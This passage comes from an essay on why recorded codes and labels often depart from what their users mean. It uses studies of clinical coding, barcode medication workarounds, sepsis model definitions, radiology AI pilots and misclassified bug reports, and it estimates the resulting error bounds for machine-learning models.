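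German doctors must mark each diagnosis as tentative, confirmed, excluded or past. Some argued that a somatoform disorder can never be confirmed, because a doctor reaches the diagnosis by excluding everything else. So when they enter "tentative", they may be as sure of the diagnosis as they can be. An analyst who cleaned the data by keeping only confirmed diagnoses would lose these patients.

A target or bonus that rewards one code can change what a blank field means. British GP practices are paid for reporting their activity on certain conditions, including depression. One academic GP told Cresswell and colleagues that a depression score was worth coding because it earned a payment, and saw no value in coding anything else from the consultation. If many doctors think this way, a missing code that carries no payment is no evidence that the patient lacked the condition. This is only one interview,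 so it gives weak support to a general claim about targets, and nothing in it suggests that anyone entered a false score. A physiotherapist in the same study expected payment to make people record more accurately.

Under time pressure, people drop fine distinctions. German doctors described taking the first code that roughly fitted and leaving the exact diagnosis to specialists. One thought even the doctors' association's leaflet summarising the psychosomatic codes was too long. A British GP estimated that interruptions could reduce a ten-minute appointment to six minutes for assessing a psychiatric patient and writing all the notes. Codes from such appointments may still be usable at a coarser level. Erler and colleagues found that German routine data showed fairly reliably whether a patient had diabetes, but not which type, so an entry for one type may mean little more than "diabetes".

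In Portuguese hospitals, specially trained physicians turn clinicians' notes into codes, which adds another stage of interpretation. Santos, Pimenta and colleagues (2026), in *Why is the data quality of hospital morbidity so heterogeneous?*, surveyed these coders in 2022 and received 162 responses. Nearly 65% of respondents agreed that clinicians' terminology differs from coding terminology, and 58% disagreed that clinicians have enough time to write in adequate detail. About two-thirds said copied and pasted text was a frequent problem, and about half said the same of unexplained acronyms. Only 39% agreed that clinicians answered their queries quickly and adequately. A coder who gets no answer may have to guess what the clinician meant, and nothing in the database marks the resulting code as a guess.

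Even so, 78% of the coders considered the data good enough for hospital funding and 75% for clinical research. These percentages reflect coders' impressions of their own and their colleagues' work, and they may not represent coders in general because only about 11% of those contacted replied.

The German, British and Portuguese studies all rely mainly on work-as-disclosed, meaning what people say about their own work, and Pohontsch and colleagues acknowledge that direct observation might have shown other practices. Their volunteers may also have been unusually interested in these patients. But complaints about time and ill-fitting terms recur in three countries with different payment systems, so German billing rules probably don't fully explain them.

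None of the three studies establishes that a team shares a particular usage. Many GPs could independently choose to record "back pain" because they face the same billing rules, without any colleague accepting or correcting the entry. They would then have similar private habits rather than a shared working meaning. A model trained on the codes would learn the same pattern whether the usage was shared or private, but the difference matters to a developer who plans to ask people what a code means. If the usage is private, each doctor can explain only their own entries.

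The last kind of obstacle is software that blocks the prescribed step or prevents people from continuing. At the main hospital site in the British study, nurses and therapists had to pick a code on some forms before they could reach the next screen. Alter describes insurance call centres where operators had to fill in customer details before the system would produce a quote. The requirement was meant to ensure complete data, but operators entered dummy data to get past it. *A chronology of definitions* summarises work by Outmazgin and Soffer, who conducted 25 interviews across five organisations and identified fictitious entries as one of six general types of workaround.

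A block can also hide the event it was meant to prevent. Alter cites research in five nursing homes where the ordering system rejected excessive doses. Staff often entered several smaller doses of the same drug that added up to the amount ordered, instead of discussing the dose with the doctor or pharmacist. A search of the records for single excessive doses would miss these patients.

### Barcode systems for giving medicines

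Barcode systems show in more detail how an obstacle affects a record. The nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the software alerts the nurse if the drug, dose, time or patient does not match the order. The nurse then gives the medicine and documents it. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied these systems at five American hospitals. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings, took part in one hospital's analysis of possible failures and examined a month of computer logs from four hospitals.

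The researchers found 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step; in one, they documented a medicine at the wrong point in the sequence; and in the other seven, they changed or added a step. The researchers identified 31 probable causes and classed 12 as organisational, 11 as technological, three as task-related, three as related to the surroundings and two as patient-related. These causes included wristbands that patients had chewed, dead batteries and computer carts that did not fit into the rooms. Labels reminding staff to scan the barcode also covered some barcodes and prevented them from scanning.

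Several of the workarounds produced entries that looked normal:

| What the nurse did | Recorded value | What a reader could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned a copy of the patient's barcode on a doorjamb or belt | Patient identity matched | The nurse checked the wristband at the bedside |
| Scanned a 10 mg syringe of morphine and gave the 4 mg ordered | 10 mg given | The patient received 10 mg |
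| Documented a tablet before the patient took it | Tablet given | The patient had swallowed it by then |
| Scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet | Full dose of the right drug | The nurse had checked every packet |

The morphine entry arose because leaving the wrong dose in the record was easier than correcting it. The system filled in the amount from the syringe's barcode, and a nurse who had given less had to change the entry and note a reason.

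Koppel and colleagues also counted how often nurses overrode the system by documenting a medicine without a confirming scan. Nurses overrode the drug scan for 10.3% of about 308,000 medicines and the patient scan for 4.2% of administrations. These figures don't measure how often nurses used workarounds, because some workarounds, such as scanning a copied wristband, produce a successful scan and no override. Overriding is a function of the system, and it requires the nurse to give a reason. In 24,620 of the 31,772 drug overrides that the researchers could classify, the user reported that the barcode would not scan, without specifying whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault.

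Direct observation gives a much higher figure. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues found workarounds in 66% of medicine administrations in hospitals that used barcode systems. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, an analysis of disguised observations in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016, examined when nurses use workarounds. The American patient safety site AHRQ PSNet lists the factors it identified as the timing of the medication round, how the patient takes the drug, the class of drug and the number of patients per nurse. At least the last factor is consistent with time pressure as an explanation. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, reports that a poor fit between technology and clinical work can easily undermine the gains in accuracy.

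### Why workarounds last

Hospitals often fail to notice workarounds this common and remove their causes. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson, who studied how hospital nurses handle everyday problems, explained why. They distinguished *first-order* problem solving, which gets the present task done, from *second-order* problem solving, which also addresses the cause or alerts someone who can. Nurses mostly did the first kind. For example, a nurse who runs out of linen can take some from the next ward, which gets the patient a clean bed but doesn't tell the person who orders linen about the shortage.

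The support desk has the same problem. Because agents close tickets when customers don't reply, whoever wrote the policy sees a high resolution rate and has no reason to doubt that customers write back. If the agents followed the policy, those tickets would stay open, and somebody would soon have to change the policy or start telephoning customers. The workaround removes the feedback that Hollnagel considered necessary for correcting a plan.

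Some workarounds are known to colleagues or managers. Alter notes that IT service desks often keep a database of known errors and their workarounds, so that colleagues can reuse a fix while someone looks for a proper solution. Managers may also allow a workaround. In one of Alter's cases, a hotel's marketing manager paid for a private network connection to get around the company's limits on internet use, and an immediate boss and the hotel's general manager tacitly supported this. *Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds* (2014), a case study of two organisations, examines how managers decide whether to prohibit a workaround or tolerate it because it might improve performance.

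In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a reason why organisations may prefer to leave a gap between their formal structures and their everyday work. They argued that organisations adopt many of these structures because funders, regulators and professions expect them, and that having them makes an organisation legitimate to outsiders. Following the structures to the letter could disrupt the work, so organisations connect the two only loosely and avoid checking closely whether they match. Meyer and Rowan called this *decoupling*.

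The German codes fit this account well. The insurer gets a valid code, the doctor gets paid, and the patient receives treatment based on the private file, so nobody in the consultation gains much from making the code agree with the file. Outside demands also influence electronic records. For *Enhancing Standardized and Structured Recording by Elderly Care Physicians*, Albers, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 doctors in Dutch nursing homes. The doctors wrote mainly for patient care, but also to satisfy funders and inspectors. One said that doctors write a lot down "just in case", much as Garfinkel's clinicians had done on paper.

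But outside demand is not enough to cause decoupling, since payment records like Garfinkel's example also serve outsiders and stay accurate. A diagnosis code is easier to decouple than an account balance because the insurer can check that the code is valid without knowing what is wrong with the patient.

Repetition makes a departure from a rule or definition seem normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in her study of the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. When seals came back damaged from successful flights, the engineers analysed the damage, accepted it as a tolerable risk, and used that judgement as the standard for the next case. At the support desk, every silent ticket that closes without a complaint makes 72 hours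 seem safer, and 60 hours then looks like a small change.

The comparison is imperfect because NASA's engineers documented the damage and accepted it through official reviews, so the official meaning of "acceptable" changed along with practice. At the support desk, only the practice changes, and someone reading the policy sees no sign of it.

A workaround can outlast the problem that prompted it. Newcomers may learn to enter five dollars as the price of free goods without learning why, and keep doing so after an update allows them to enter zero. If the team switches to zero, the purchase records will show free goods at two prices.

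### Workarounds that protect people and workarounds that endanger them

Gasser's engineers were compensating for a known fault, and a colleague who entered the true conditions would have got wrong answers. The benefit of the German doctors' mild codes is less certain. They may spare a patient trouble with an insurer, but Pohontsch and colleagues note that diagnoses that depart from the official criteria may hinder communication with specialists and lead to inadequate treatment. A doctor who has only the codes cannot consult the private file available to the patient's own GP.

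Other workarounds save time but put patients at risk. Koppel and colleagues found that some staff took all of a patient's pills out of their packets and stuck the barcodes on a sleeve or cart, so that they could scan them in one motion. If the patient could not take every pill, the unlabelled ones stayed on the cart, and more collected as it went from room to room. Some workarounds both help and endanger the same patient. Staff muted the scanners' alarms to avoid disturbing patients, and then could not hear a warning that they had the wrong patient. *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) describes an inevitable tension in using workarounds to be a "good nurse".

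Van der Veen and colleagues found that workarounds were associated with medication errors, 78% of which were omissions. This does not prove that the workarounds caused the errors, since a nurse with too many patients may both use more workarounds and miss more doses. The overall association also doesn't show which workarounds are dangerous. Two-thirds of administrations involved a workaround, so many workarounds are presumably harmless.

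The record may also cause harm later. The patient who received 4 mg of morphine from a 10 mg syringe got the dose the doctor had ordered, but another doctor, or a model that recommends doses, may take the recorded 10 mg as the amount this patient has already tolerated.

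## When a label does not mean what the model's users take it to mean

A developer who trained a dosing model on that hospital's records would probably take the amount from the field for the dose given. The 10 mg entry would then become a label, even though no one had decided it was right. To turn records into labels, developers usually choose a field, decide which answer each value stands for, drop the cases that don't fit, and hold back some of the rest for testing.

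One widely used practice dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. In *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) explain that the labels came from a field guide with a third group, mushrooms of unknown edibility, which the dataset counts as poisonous. Nobody recorded which mushrooms these were. "Poisonous" therefore means "poisonous or not known to be safe", which suits someone deciding what to eat but would mislead a chemist looking for toxins. Högberg and colleagues also warn that hospitals may have used the same label somewhat differently, so a dataset that pools their records may contain several meanings of that label.

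A test set from the same records cannot reveal that users misunderstand a label. The score is the share of test cases in which the model's answer matches the recorded value, so it does not depend on what users think the label means. Suppose two support desks have identical tickets and records, and some tickets were marked "resolved" after 72 hours of silence from the customer. Managers at one desk accept this as the meaning of "resolved", while managers at the other think it means that the customer confirmed the fix. A model would get the same score at both desks, but its answers would mislead only the managers who expect a confirmation. Testing on next month's tickets would not help, because the same agents would have closed them in the same way.

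### How far a score against the record can mislead

Someone who knows how often the record matches the users' meaning can still work out how misleading the model's score might be. Suppose the label is yes-or-no. Let *a* be the share of cases where the model agrees with the record, and *c* the share where the record agrees with the users' meaning. Let *x* be the unknown share where both are true.

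1. Where both agreements hold, the model is right for the users. These cases make up *x*.
2. Where only one holds, the model is wrong for the users. It has either copied an entry that was wrong for them or departed from one that was right.
3. Where neither holds, the model is right again, because with only two possible answers, contradicting a wrong entry produces the right one. These cases make up 1 − *a* − *c* + *x*.
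4. The model's accuracy for the users is therefore 1 − *a* − *c* + 2*x*.
5. The value of *x* cannot exceed the smaller of *a* and *c*. If *a* + *c* is at least 1, it also cannot be less than *a* + *c* − 1.

Putting these limits into the formula gives a range for the accuracy:

*a* + *c* − 1 ≤ accuracy for the users ≤ 1 − |*a* − *c*|

Suppose that, in 1,000 cases, a model agrees with the record on 95% and disagrees on 50 cases, while the record matches the users' meaning on 80% and is wrong on 200 cases. By the users' meaning, the model is correct in 750 cases if all 50 disagreements fall among the record's 800 correct entries, and in 850 if they all fall among its 200 wrong ones. Its accuracy for the users is therefore between 75% and 85%, and would be 77% if its disagreements with the record were independent of the record's errors.

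A model that followed the users' meaning perfectly would agree with this record in exactly 80% of cases. A model that scores 95% therefore does not follow it perfectly, and a developer who always picked the highest score would reject the model that did. Above 80%, each further point of agreement with the record lowers the highest accuracy the model could have under the users' meaning. In the support desk example, the record matched the policy on 70% of tickets. The two models that tied at 90% against the record scored 80% and 60% against the policy, the highest and lowest accuracy possible given those figures.

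With three or more possible answers, the limits stay the same if *a* + *c* is at least 1. But a model that contradicts a wrong entry may give another wrong answer, so the 77% no longer follows.

To find *c*, someone has to apply the users' meaning to a sample of cases, because the record alone does not contain it. They can then score the model directly on that sample, so the range is most useful when *c* comes from an earlier audit of the records, or when nobody has built the model yet and a manager wants to know how informative a good score would be.

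### One sepsis model and three official definitions

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects rare conditions. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In one recent study, 2.9% of patient encounters met the definition of sepsis that the researchers used for training. A model that always answered "no sepsis" would have been right in about 97% of them. Researchers therefore use measures that depend on how well a model separates patients with the condition from those without it.

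*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a model from Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, in the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system. The researchers trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters, labelled using an official definition called Sepsis-3. The model then scored patients every 15 minutes during 198,494 later encounters, and clinicians did not see the scores. The researchers used the health records to determine which encounters met each of three official definitions.

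| Official definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (used in training) | Clinical research and model development | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on the quality of US hospitals | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen encounter with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for scores that separate the two groups perfectly.

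AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged encounters that have sepsis, and recall is the share of sepsis encounters that the model flags. Lowering the alert threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random scores give an AUPRC about equal to the incidence, which is 2.9% of encounters here, so 0.24 is better than it looks.

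The model separated patients best under SEP-1, a definition it was not trained on. Its AUPRC was highest under Sepsis-3, but sepsis was also most common under that definition, and Dutta and colleagues note that incidence affects AUPRC but not AUROC. The AUPRC was about 13 times that of random scores under SEP-1, eight times under Sepsis-3 and six times under the Adult Sepsis Event. These results therefore do not support the rule that a model does best on the definition used for its labels. SEP-1 may pick out patients whose vital signs are more obviously abnormal.

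The definitions also identify different patients. In 135,163 encounters, the patient left the emergency department without being admitted. Of these, 374 met Sepsis-3, 44 met SEP-1 and only six met the Adult Sepsis Event surveillance definition, presumably because it requires sustained antibiotic treatment. A hospital that judged its emergency alerts by the surveillance definition would count nearly every alert for these patients as false.

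All three definitions are official. The study shows how much the same model's scores on the same patients can change when the definition changes. It did not measure what clinicians in these hospitals mean when they call a patient septic.

Comparisons between separate studies are harder to interpret. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* (Zhang, Kirchler and Wang, 2026) pooled results for 98 models from 36 studies. The average AUROC was 0.87 overall and 0.93 for models whose labels came from the kind of diagnosis codes hospitals use for billing. These codes may be easier to predict than sepsis itself, but the studies also differed in their patients, data and methods, any of which could explain the gap.

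### When clinicians recognised sepsis

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the same version of the Epic model in 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. They used a measure closer to clinicians' own judgement, taking the earliest order for an antibiotic, a lactate test or a culture of body fluid as a sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. They then checked how well the model had separated patients with sepsis from those without by that moment.

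The model did almost as well when the researchers used scores from before clinicians acted (AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 across the four systems) as when they used scores from before the patient met Sepsis-3 (0.82 to 0.92). For the patients it correctly flagged, the median warning before clinicians acted ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. The choice of reference point changed the warning time most at Oregon Health & Science University, where the median was 10.3 hours before patients met the criteria but only 3.4 hours before the clinicians' first order.

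These results concern when clinicians acted, not which patients they considered septic, because Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3 to decide who had sepsis. An alert counted as false if the patient never met those criteria, even if doctors treated the patient for sepsis. The researchers acknowledge that Sepsis-3 labels agree imperfectly with physicians' chart reviews and leave out anyone who never received cultures and antibiotics.

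An alert can also help create its own label. A doctor who sees an alert may order a culture and antibiotics, and the researchers used these orders to help identify Sepsis-3 cases. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. But all four systems were already using alerts from the older version, so the historical rates may include some of the same effect.

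### Five radiology tools that disappointed in practice

Few hospitals test a model against several definitions before buying it. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how managers in the radiology department of a large American hospital decided which AI tools to adopt. Most of the managers also practised as radiologists. The researchers followed them for 11 months in 2019, observing 31 evaluation meetings and conducting 22 interviews. The hospital piloted five tools with high published scores, and all five fell short of expectations.

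| Tool | Source of the developers' labels | What the hospital compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour: outlines three regions of a tumour | Outlines by one of four experts, revised and approved by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age: estimates a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray | Average of three paediatric radiologists' assessments | Average of two paediatric radiologists' assessments |
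| Mammogram: marks suspicious areas and classifies them | Biopsy results within 120 days | Mostly one breast radiologist's diagnosis |
| Breast ultrasound: classifies areas that a doctor has marked | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis at one year | Biopsy or a three-month follow-up for some cases, one radiologist's assessment for most |
| Chest triage: sorts chest X-rays so that urgent cases come first | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Agreed diagnosis of two senior chest radiologists |

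The managers had first looked at the published scores and the labellers' qualifications. When the pilots went badly, they began to ask how the labellers had worked. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the finding as a gap between know-what (knowledge that people can state as an answer or rule) and know-how (the practised skill experts use to reach and check their answers). The labels contained the experts' answers without the work that normally makes those answers reliable.

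The breast ultrasound tool based its answer on two cropped images, while the hospital's radiologists also considered the patient's clinical details. Managers discovered that the radiologists who read images for the mammogram tool's developers had not looked at earlier images of the same patient, because the developers wanted a like-for-like comparison with the software. A radiologist who ignored earlier images in ordinary practice would be committing malpractice. The table of labels lists biopsies for this tool, so the restriction may have affected the labels less than the radiologists' scores, which the tool had reportedly beaten.

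Other mismatches were about definitions. The chest tool classified an enlarged heart as "abnormal". The managers changed this label to "normal" for their pilot, which altered how many patients moved up the queue. Two radiologists can agree on the size of a heart and still disagree about whether the patient belongs in a queue for urgent cases, so better images or more skilled readers would not have settled the matter. In bone age assessment, physicians use different atlases of hand X-rays, and one manager wondered whether the algorithm had learned a different standard from the hospital's. Neuroradiology also has several standards for outlining tumours, and they produce different outlines.

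Labellers may disagree because some lack know-how or because they define the label differently. To check which, a developer can give them everything they would use in practice and ask them to label the same cases again. If a labeller changes a label, they probably lacked information or a step of the usual work the first time. If labellers have the same information, agree on what it shows and still choose different labels, they are probably using different definitions.

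Neither explanation accounts for everything that went wrong. Radiologists often disagree about the same image, sometimes with their own earlier reading, and no outside test can settle a child's bone age. The bone age tool had also never been used outside the hospital where its developers built it, so unfamiliar equipment or patients may have contributed. The pilots' own labels were weak too. In most cases the hospital judged the mammogram tool, which had learned from biopsies, against the opinion of a single radiologist, who was sometimes wrong when the two disagreed.

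Three of the tools went forward anyway. Managers thought the existing ways of measuring brain tumours and bone age were poor enough to make an imperfect tool worth exploring. They accepted the chest tool because radiologists would still read every X-ray, so wrongly marking one as urgent would do little harm as long as the tool did not miss truly urgent cases. The two breast tools were less certain to proceed because the managers could not identify a benefit that outweighed the risk of errors and extra work.

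### Bug reports that were not about bugs

Mismatches are easier to count in software projects, because the discussion and code change for a report often show what the problem turned out to be. Users and developers file reports in a tracking system and give each one a type, such as "bug" or "feature request". Researchers who want to predict where faults will occur can collect past bugs with a simple database query.

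In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) checked what such a query returns. They read 7,401 closed and fixed reports from five open-source projects, along with the comments, and looked at the code change when the problem was still unclear. They counted a report as a bug if fixing the problem required correcting what the code does. One author classified every report, and another reclassified the 3,093 that seemed to have the wrong type. They settled 340 conflicts together, and the inspections took 725 hours.

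By Herzig and colleagues' rules, 42.6% of all reports had the wrong type. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% were something else: 9.0% asked for improvements, 5.1% concerned documentation, 3.9% asked for new features, 2.8% concerned reorganising code, and 13.0% fell into a mixed group. The researchers also linked reports to the files that developers had changed. On average across the five projects, 39% of the files with at least one supposed bug had never had one under these rules. The researchers warn that a model trained on the original labels would predict changes to the code rather than the defects its users want to know about.

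Someone filed a report that the web server Tomcat ignored a setting. The developers fixed this by correcting the spelling in the documentation, so under the rules it was a documentation issue. The person who filed the report had presumably followed the instructions and found that they did not work, and it is reasonable to call that a "bug".

Herzig and colleagues suspected that differences of this kind were the main cause. Users tend to call any problem a bug, the person who files a report chooses its type, and developers gain little by changing it after the fix. Many tracking systems also select "bug" by default. The 33.8% therefore includes reports from people who used the word in a wider sense and from people who never chose a type, and the study did not count them separately. The wider usage is fairly stable, since the share ranged from 25% to 41% across the projects, and people rarely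 correct it. But developers don't need the label to fix a problem, so it is unclear whether anyone relies on it. A model trained on the column would learn the wider usage and the default together.

Later studies found similar shares. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) describes a manual check of 11,295 reports filed as bugs, with a median of 42.3% wrongly labelled. In *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results* (2026), Asad, Yasir and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 55,000 reports in five collections that researchers use to test bug-finding software. On average, 34.82% of the supposed bugs were not bugs. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Asad and colleagues took their categories from Herzig and colleagues, whose result the 2019 study set out to replicate. It shows that similar rules give similar results in many projects, but not that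 developers agree on what counts as a bug.

Other researchers have found very different figures. *A Bug or a Suggestion?* (2019) contrasts the 33.8% with an estimate of 499 to 587 misclassified bugs among 59,447 reports for the database MySQL, or about 1%. Its own rough estimate for another set of projects was 10% to 15%. People may file reports more carefully in some projects than in others, but the paper also points out that reviewers may differ on what counts as misclassified. Herzig and colleagues acknowledged that other rules would certainly have changed their results, so they published their complete rules.

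Asad and colleagues also measured how the labels affect test results for six techniques that take a bug report and rank the project's files by how likely they are to contain the fault. A common measure gives each report one point if the first correct file is at the top of the list, half a point if it is second, a third of a point if it is third, and so on, then averages the points. Removing the non-bugs from the test set lowered this average for all six techniques, by 4.68% to 21.74%.

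The original test had therefore overstated the accuracy of every technique. The oldest and simplest one matches words in the report with words in the files. Non-bugs made up only about a third of the reports, but 53% of those for which this technique put a correct file first. Some non-bug reports may be easier to match because they name the code concerned. One report about a misspelt word, for instance, listed the files that contained it. The order of the six techniques stayed the same, so a developer relying on the original results would still have chosen the right one, but would have been too optimistic about whether any of them was good enough.

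Some researchers now replace the original labels before they test anything. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) describes labels on the software-hosting site GitHub as information that each project manages in its own way, and it assigns its own types instead. *LabelMate* (2026) reports that the original labels often differ from those that language models choose from the same list, and calls it problematic to treat the originals as ground truth. Replacing the labels makes projects comparable but substitutes the researchers' definition for each project's own usage, so it suits a study of faults in general better than a tool for one team.

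### Label noise and a different definition

Herzig and Asad both call the misclassified reports "noise". In machine learning, *label noise* covers many kinds of wrong label, but the word "noise" suggests scattered mistakes. Scattered mistakes affect a model very differently from a label that people consistently use with a second meaning.

Suppose agents at the support desk follow the policy but click the wrong value on a random 20% of tickets. Of 100 tickets with a confirmed fix, about 80 will be marked "resolved" and 20 "not resolved". A model that learns the most common answer for each kind of ticket will still match the policy every time, although it will score only about 80% against the faulty record. More tickets will make the most common answer clearer.

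Random noise in the labels makes a good model look worse than it is, but a definition that differs from the policy can make a model look much better than it is for its users. When a team habitually closes silent tickets after 72 hours, for example, a model that learns the most common answer for these tickets always matches the record, even though that answer contradicts the policy.

Relabelling can help distinguish random slips from the use of a different definition. People will often change their answers the second time if they slipped, but will repeat them if they are following a different definition. Disputes caused by a different definition will also tend to involve a recognisable kind of case, such as silent tickets or misspelt documentation.

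*An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) found such a concentration of errors when language models classified issue reports. The models misclassified 12.2% of "intrinsic" bugs, which originate in a project's own code, and 50.6% of "extrinsic" bugs, whose cause lies outside it, for example in a changed library. In most of the errors on extrinsic bugs, the model answered "not a bug". Definitions can easily differ on whether a program has a bug when a change elsewhere breaks it, but difficult cases also lead to ordinary mistakes. In 27.1% of the responses that wrongly rejected an extrinsic bug, the model first reached the correct label and then abandoned it, which looks more like uncertainty than consistent use of a different definition.

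### Would more labellers or better guidelines solve the problem?

Adding labellers helps correct random mistakes. If each labeller independently gives the right answer 80% of the time, a majority of three will be right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. This calculation doesn't hold if the labellers share a meaning that differs from the users'. If five agents all close tickets after 72 hours without a reply, they will all give the same label, but it will still contradict the policy.

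High agreement between labellers is weak evidence that a label means what users think it means. Two of the researchers in Asad's study independently labelled 382 reports using the rules from 2013, and their agreement was 0.842 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This shows that people can apply those rules consistently, but a project's developers might still classify the same reports differently.

A majority vote hides differences in what labellers take a label to mean. If three labellers count silence as a resolution and two don't, every silent ticket gets the label "resolved" and the minority's view disappears from the data. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers on data labelling and criticise the common practice of treating disagreement as noise. They argue that disagreement often contains information about real ambiguity and about differences between people.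 Much of their evidence concerns topics like hate speech and personal safety, where a labeller's background affects the answer. The argument is weaker where some answers are simply mistakes, such as a misread bone fracture or a misclicked menu. Keeping the individual votes takes little effort and lets a developer check which kind of disagreement is present.

Better guidelines can change the meaning that labellers apply. Asad and colleagues tested their language model with the 2013 guidelines as written and with a version they had shortened and clarified. The model found 65% of the bugs in a hand-labelled set with the original wording and 88% with the revised wording, although a slightly larger share of the reports it called bugs were not bugs. The new wording helped the model follow the definition more closely, but the test could not show whether users of the software wanted that definition.

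Labelling guidelines are official definitions too, and whoever writes them has to choose what each label means. If a guideline told radiologists to mark every enlarged heart as abnormal, the labels would be more consistent, but they would not be more useful to managers who wanted a queue of urgent cases. Asking labellers only for facts and then applying a rule to get the label does not help either, if people who judged the whole case would answer differently.

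Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and testing the model on each, as Dutta and colleagues in effect did for sepsis. Högberg and colleagues also describe a project in which a model sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. After the researchers merged the types into five, a new model reached 92%. The second score is higher partly because sorting terrain into fewer types is easier. Whether the new model is better depends on which differences in terrain matter to the people choosing a landing site.

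More labellers and better guidelines can therefore solve the problem only if the labels follow what the model's users mean by the term. The most direct check is to have those users label a random sample of cases. A sample of about 380, like the one Asad and colleagues used, is enough to estimate, to within about five percentage points, how often the record matches the users' meaning. The same cases can also be used to test the model. Labelling them would take around 25 hours at four minutes each, the time Herzig and colleagues needed per report. Rare conditions require a larger or more targeted sample, since 380 random encounters from the Mass General Brigham study would include only about 11 with sepsis, even under the broadest of the three definitions.

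## What happens when a system is built from the written rule

A developer who distrusts an organisation's records can build the system from its policies instead. A policy is explicit and already approved, and using it avoids having to relabel hundreds of old cases. The developer can write the rule as program code, train a model to detect the facts the rule mentions and then apply the rule in code, or give a language model the text and ask for a verdict. Some software leaves little choice, such as electronic rostering systems for nurses, which require a hospital to codify formally how it draws up rosters, as Drake notes in *eRoster Policy*, an analysis of 27 written policies.

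### The argument, premise by premise

The main worry about such systems rests on a short argument:

1. An organisation's documents state the official definition of a term.
2. A system built from those documents applies that definition.
3. Whether the system's answers are right for the people who use them depends on how the team applies the term in practice.
4. The system therefore gives wrong answers in the cases where the official definition and the working meaning differ.

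At the support desk from the earlier example, a system built from the policy would count 500 tickets as open. The planner who sets next week's staffing relies on what the agents mean by "open", and by their usage only 200 tickets are. If the planner used the system's figure, they would staff the desk for two and a half times that many tickets.

The conclusion applies only to cases where the two meanings differ. A developer still has to find out how many such cases there are and how serious each one is, because a policy that differs from practice in five tickets out of 1,000 may do no noticeable harm.

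A system built from the documents may not apply the official definition. The documents may contain a definition that the organisation has since replaced, or none at all. If there is none, the developer or the model supplies one, which may be closer to the team's usage or further from it. A system may also misapply a clear definition. Some of its errors will then occur in cases where policy and practice agree, so comparing policy with practice would not reveal them.

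The premise about practice is false when the team follows the document, or when the person who needs the answer wants the official definition, as an auditor would when checking how many customers had confirmed a fix. The harm is smaller if someone who knows the team's habits reviews each answer before anyone acts on it.

In HindSight's collection, the anaesthetist Alistair Hellewell notes that hospitals usually design their standard operating procedures for non-emergency work. When a patient arrives with a ruptured aorta, theatre staff skip or shorten some steps because they have to stop the bleeding quickly. Hellewell has known staff to be reprimanded for this after a patient did badly, but when the patient does well, often nobody notes the departure. A system that checked operations against the written procedures would report a violation in both cases.

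### The condition of the documents

Surveys of health service policies suggest that developers should check the documents before building from them. Cousins, Richards and colleagues (2022) collected 113 policies on introducing new procedures from hospital organisations in England and Wales for *Healthcare organization policy recommendations for the governance of surgical innovation*. Fifty had passed their planned review date when the researchers received them, and five had no review date. Some policies let a local committee approve a procedure new to the hospital only if it was "established" in clinical practice, but none defined the term. A developer who automated one of these policies would have to invent a definition.

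Missing definitions can be a bigger problem than missed review dates. *The management of patients who self-harm in adult inpatient mental health settings* (Sharp, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) examined 56 policies from 35 English mental health trusts, the bodies that run the services. Ten policies were out of date, by 18 months at most. But 29 of the 35 trusts did not define self-harm in any of these policies. Four used the definition from the 2011 national guideline, which covers self-poisoning or self-injury regardless of motive. Of the other two, one excluded attempted suicide and the other restricted the term to non-fatal acts.

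A patient who survives an overdose taken with intent to die has therefore self-harmed under the national definition but not under one of these local definitions. At the 29 trusts without a definition, a system would have to use the national one or the public meaning. Sharp and colleagues warn that without a shared definition, what staff record as self-harm may depend on their own interpretation, though the study did not look at records or what staff do.

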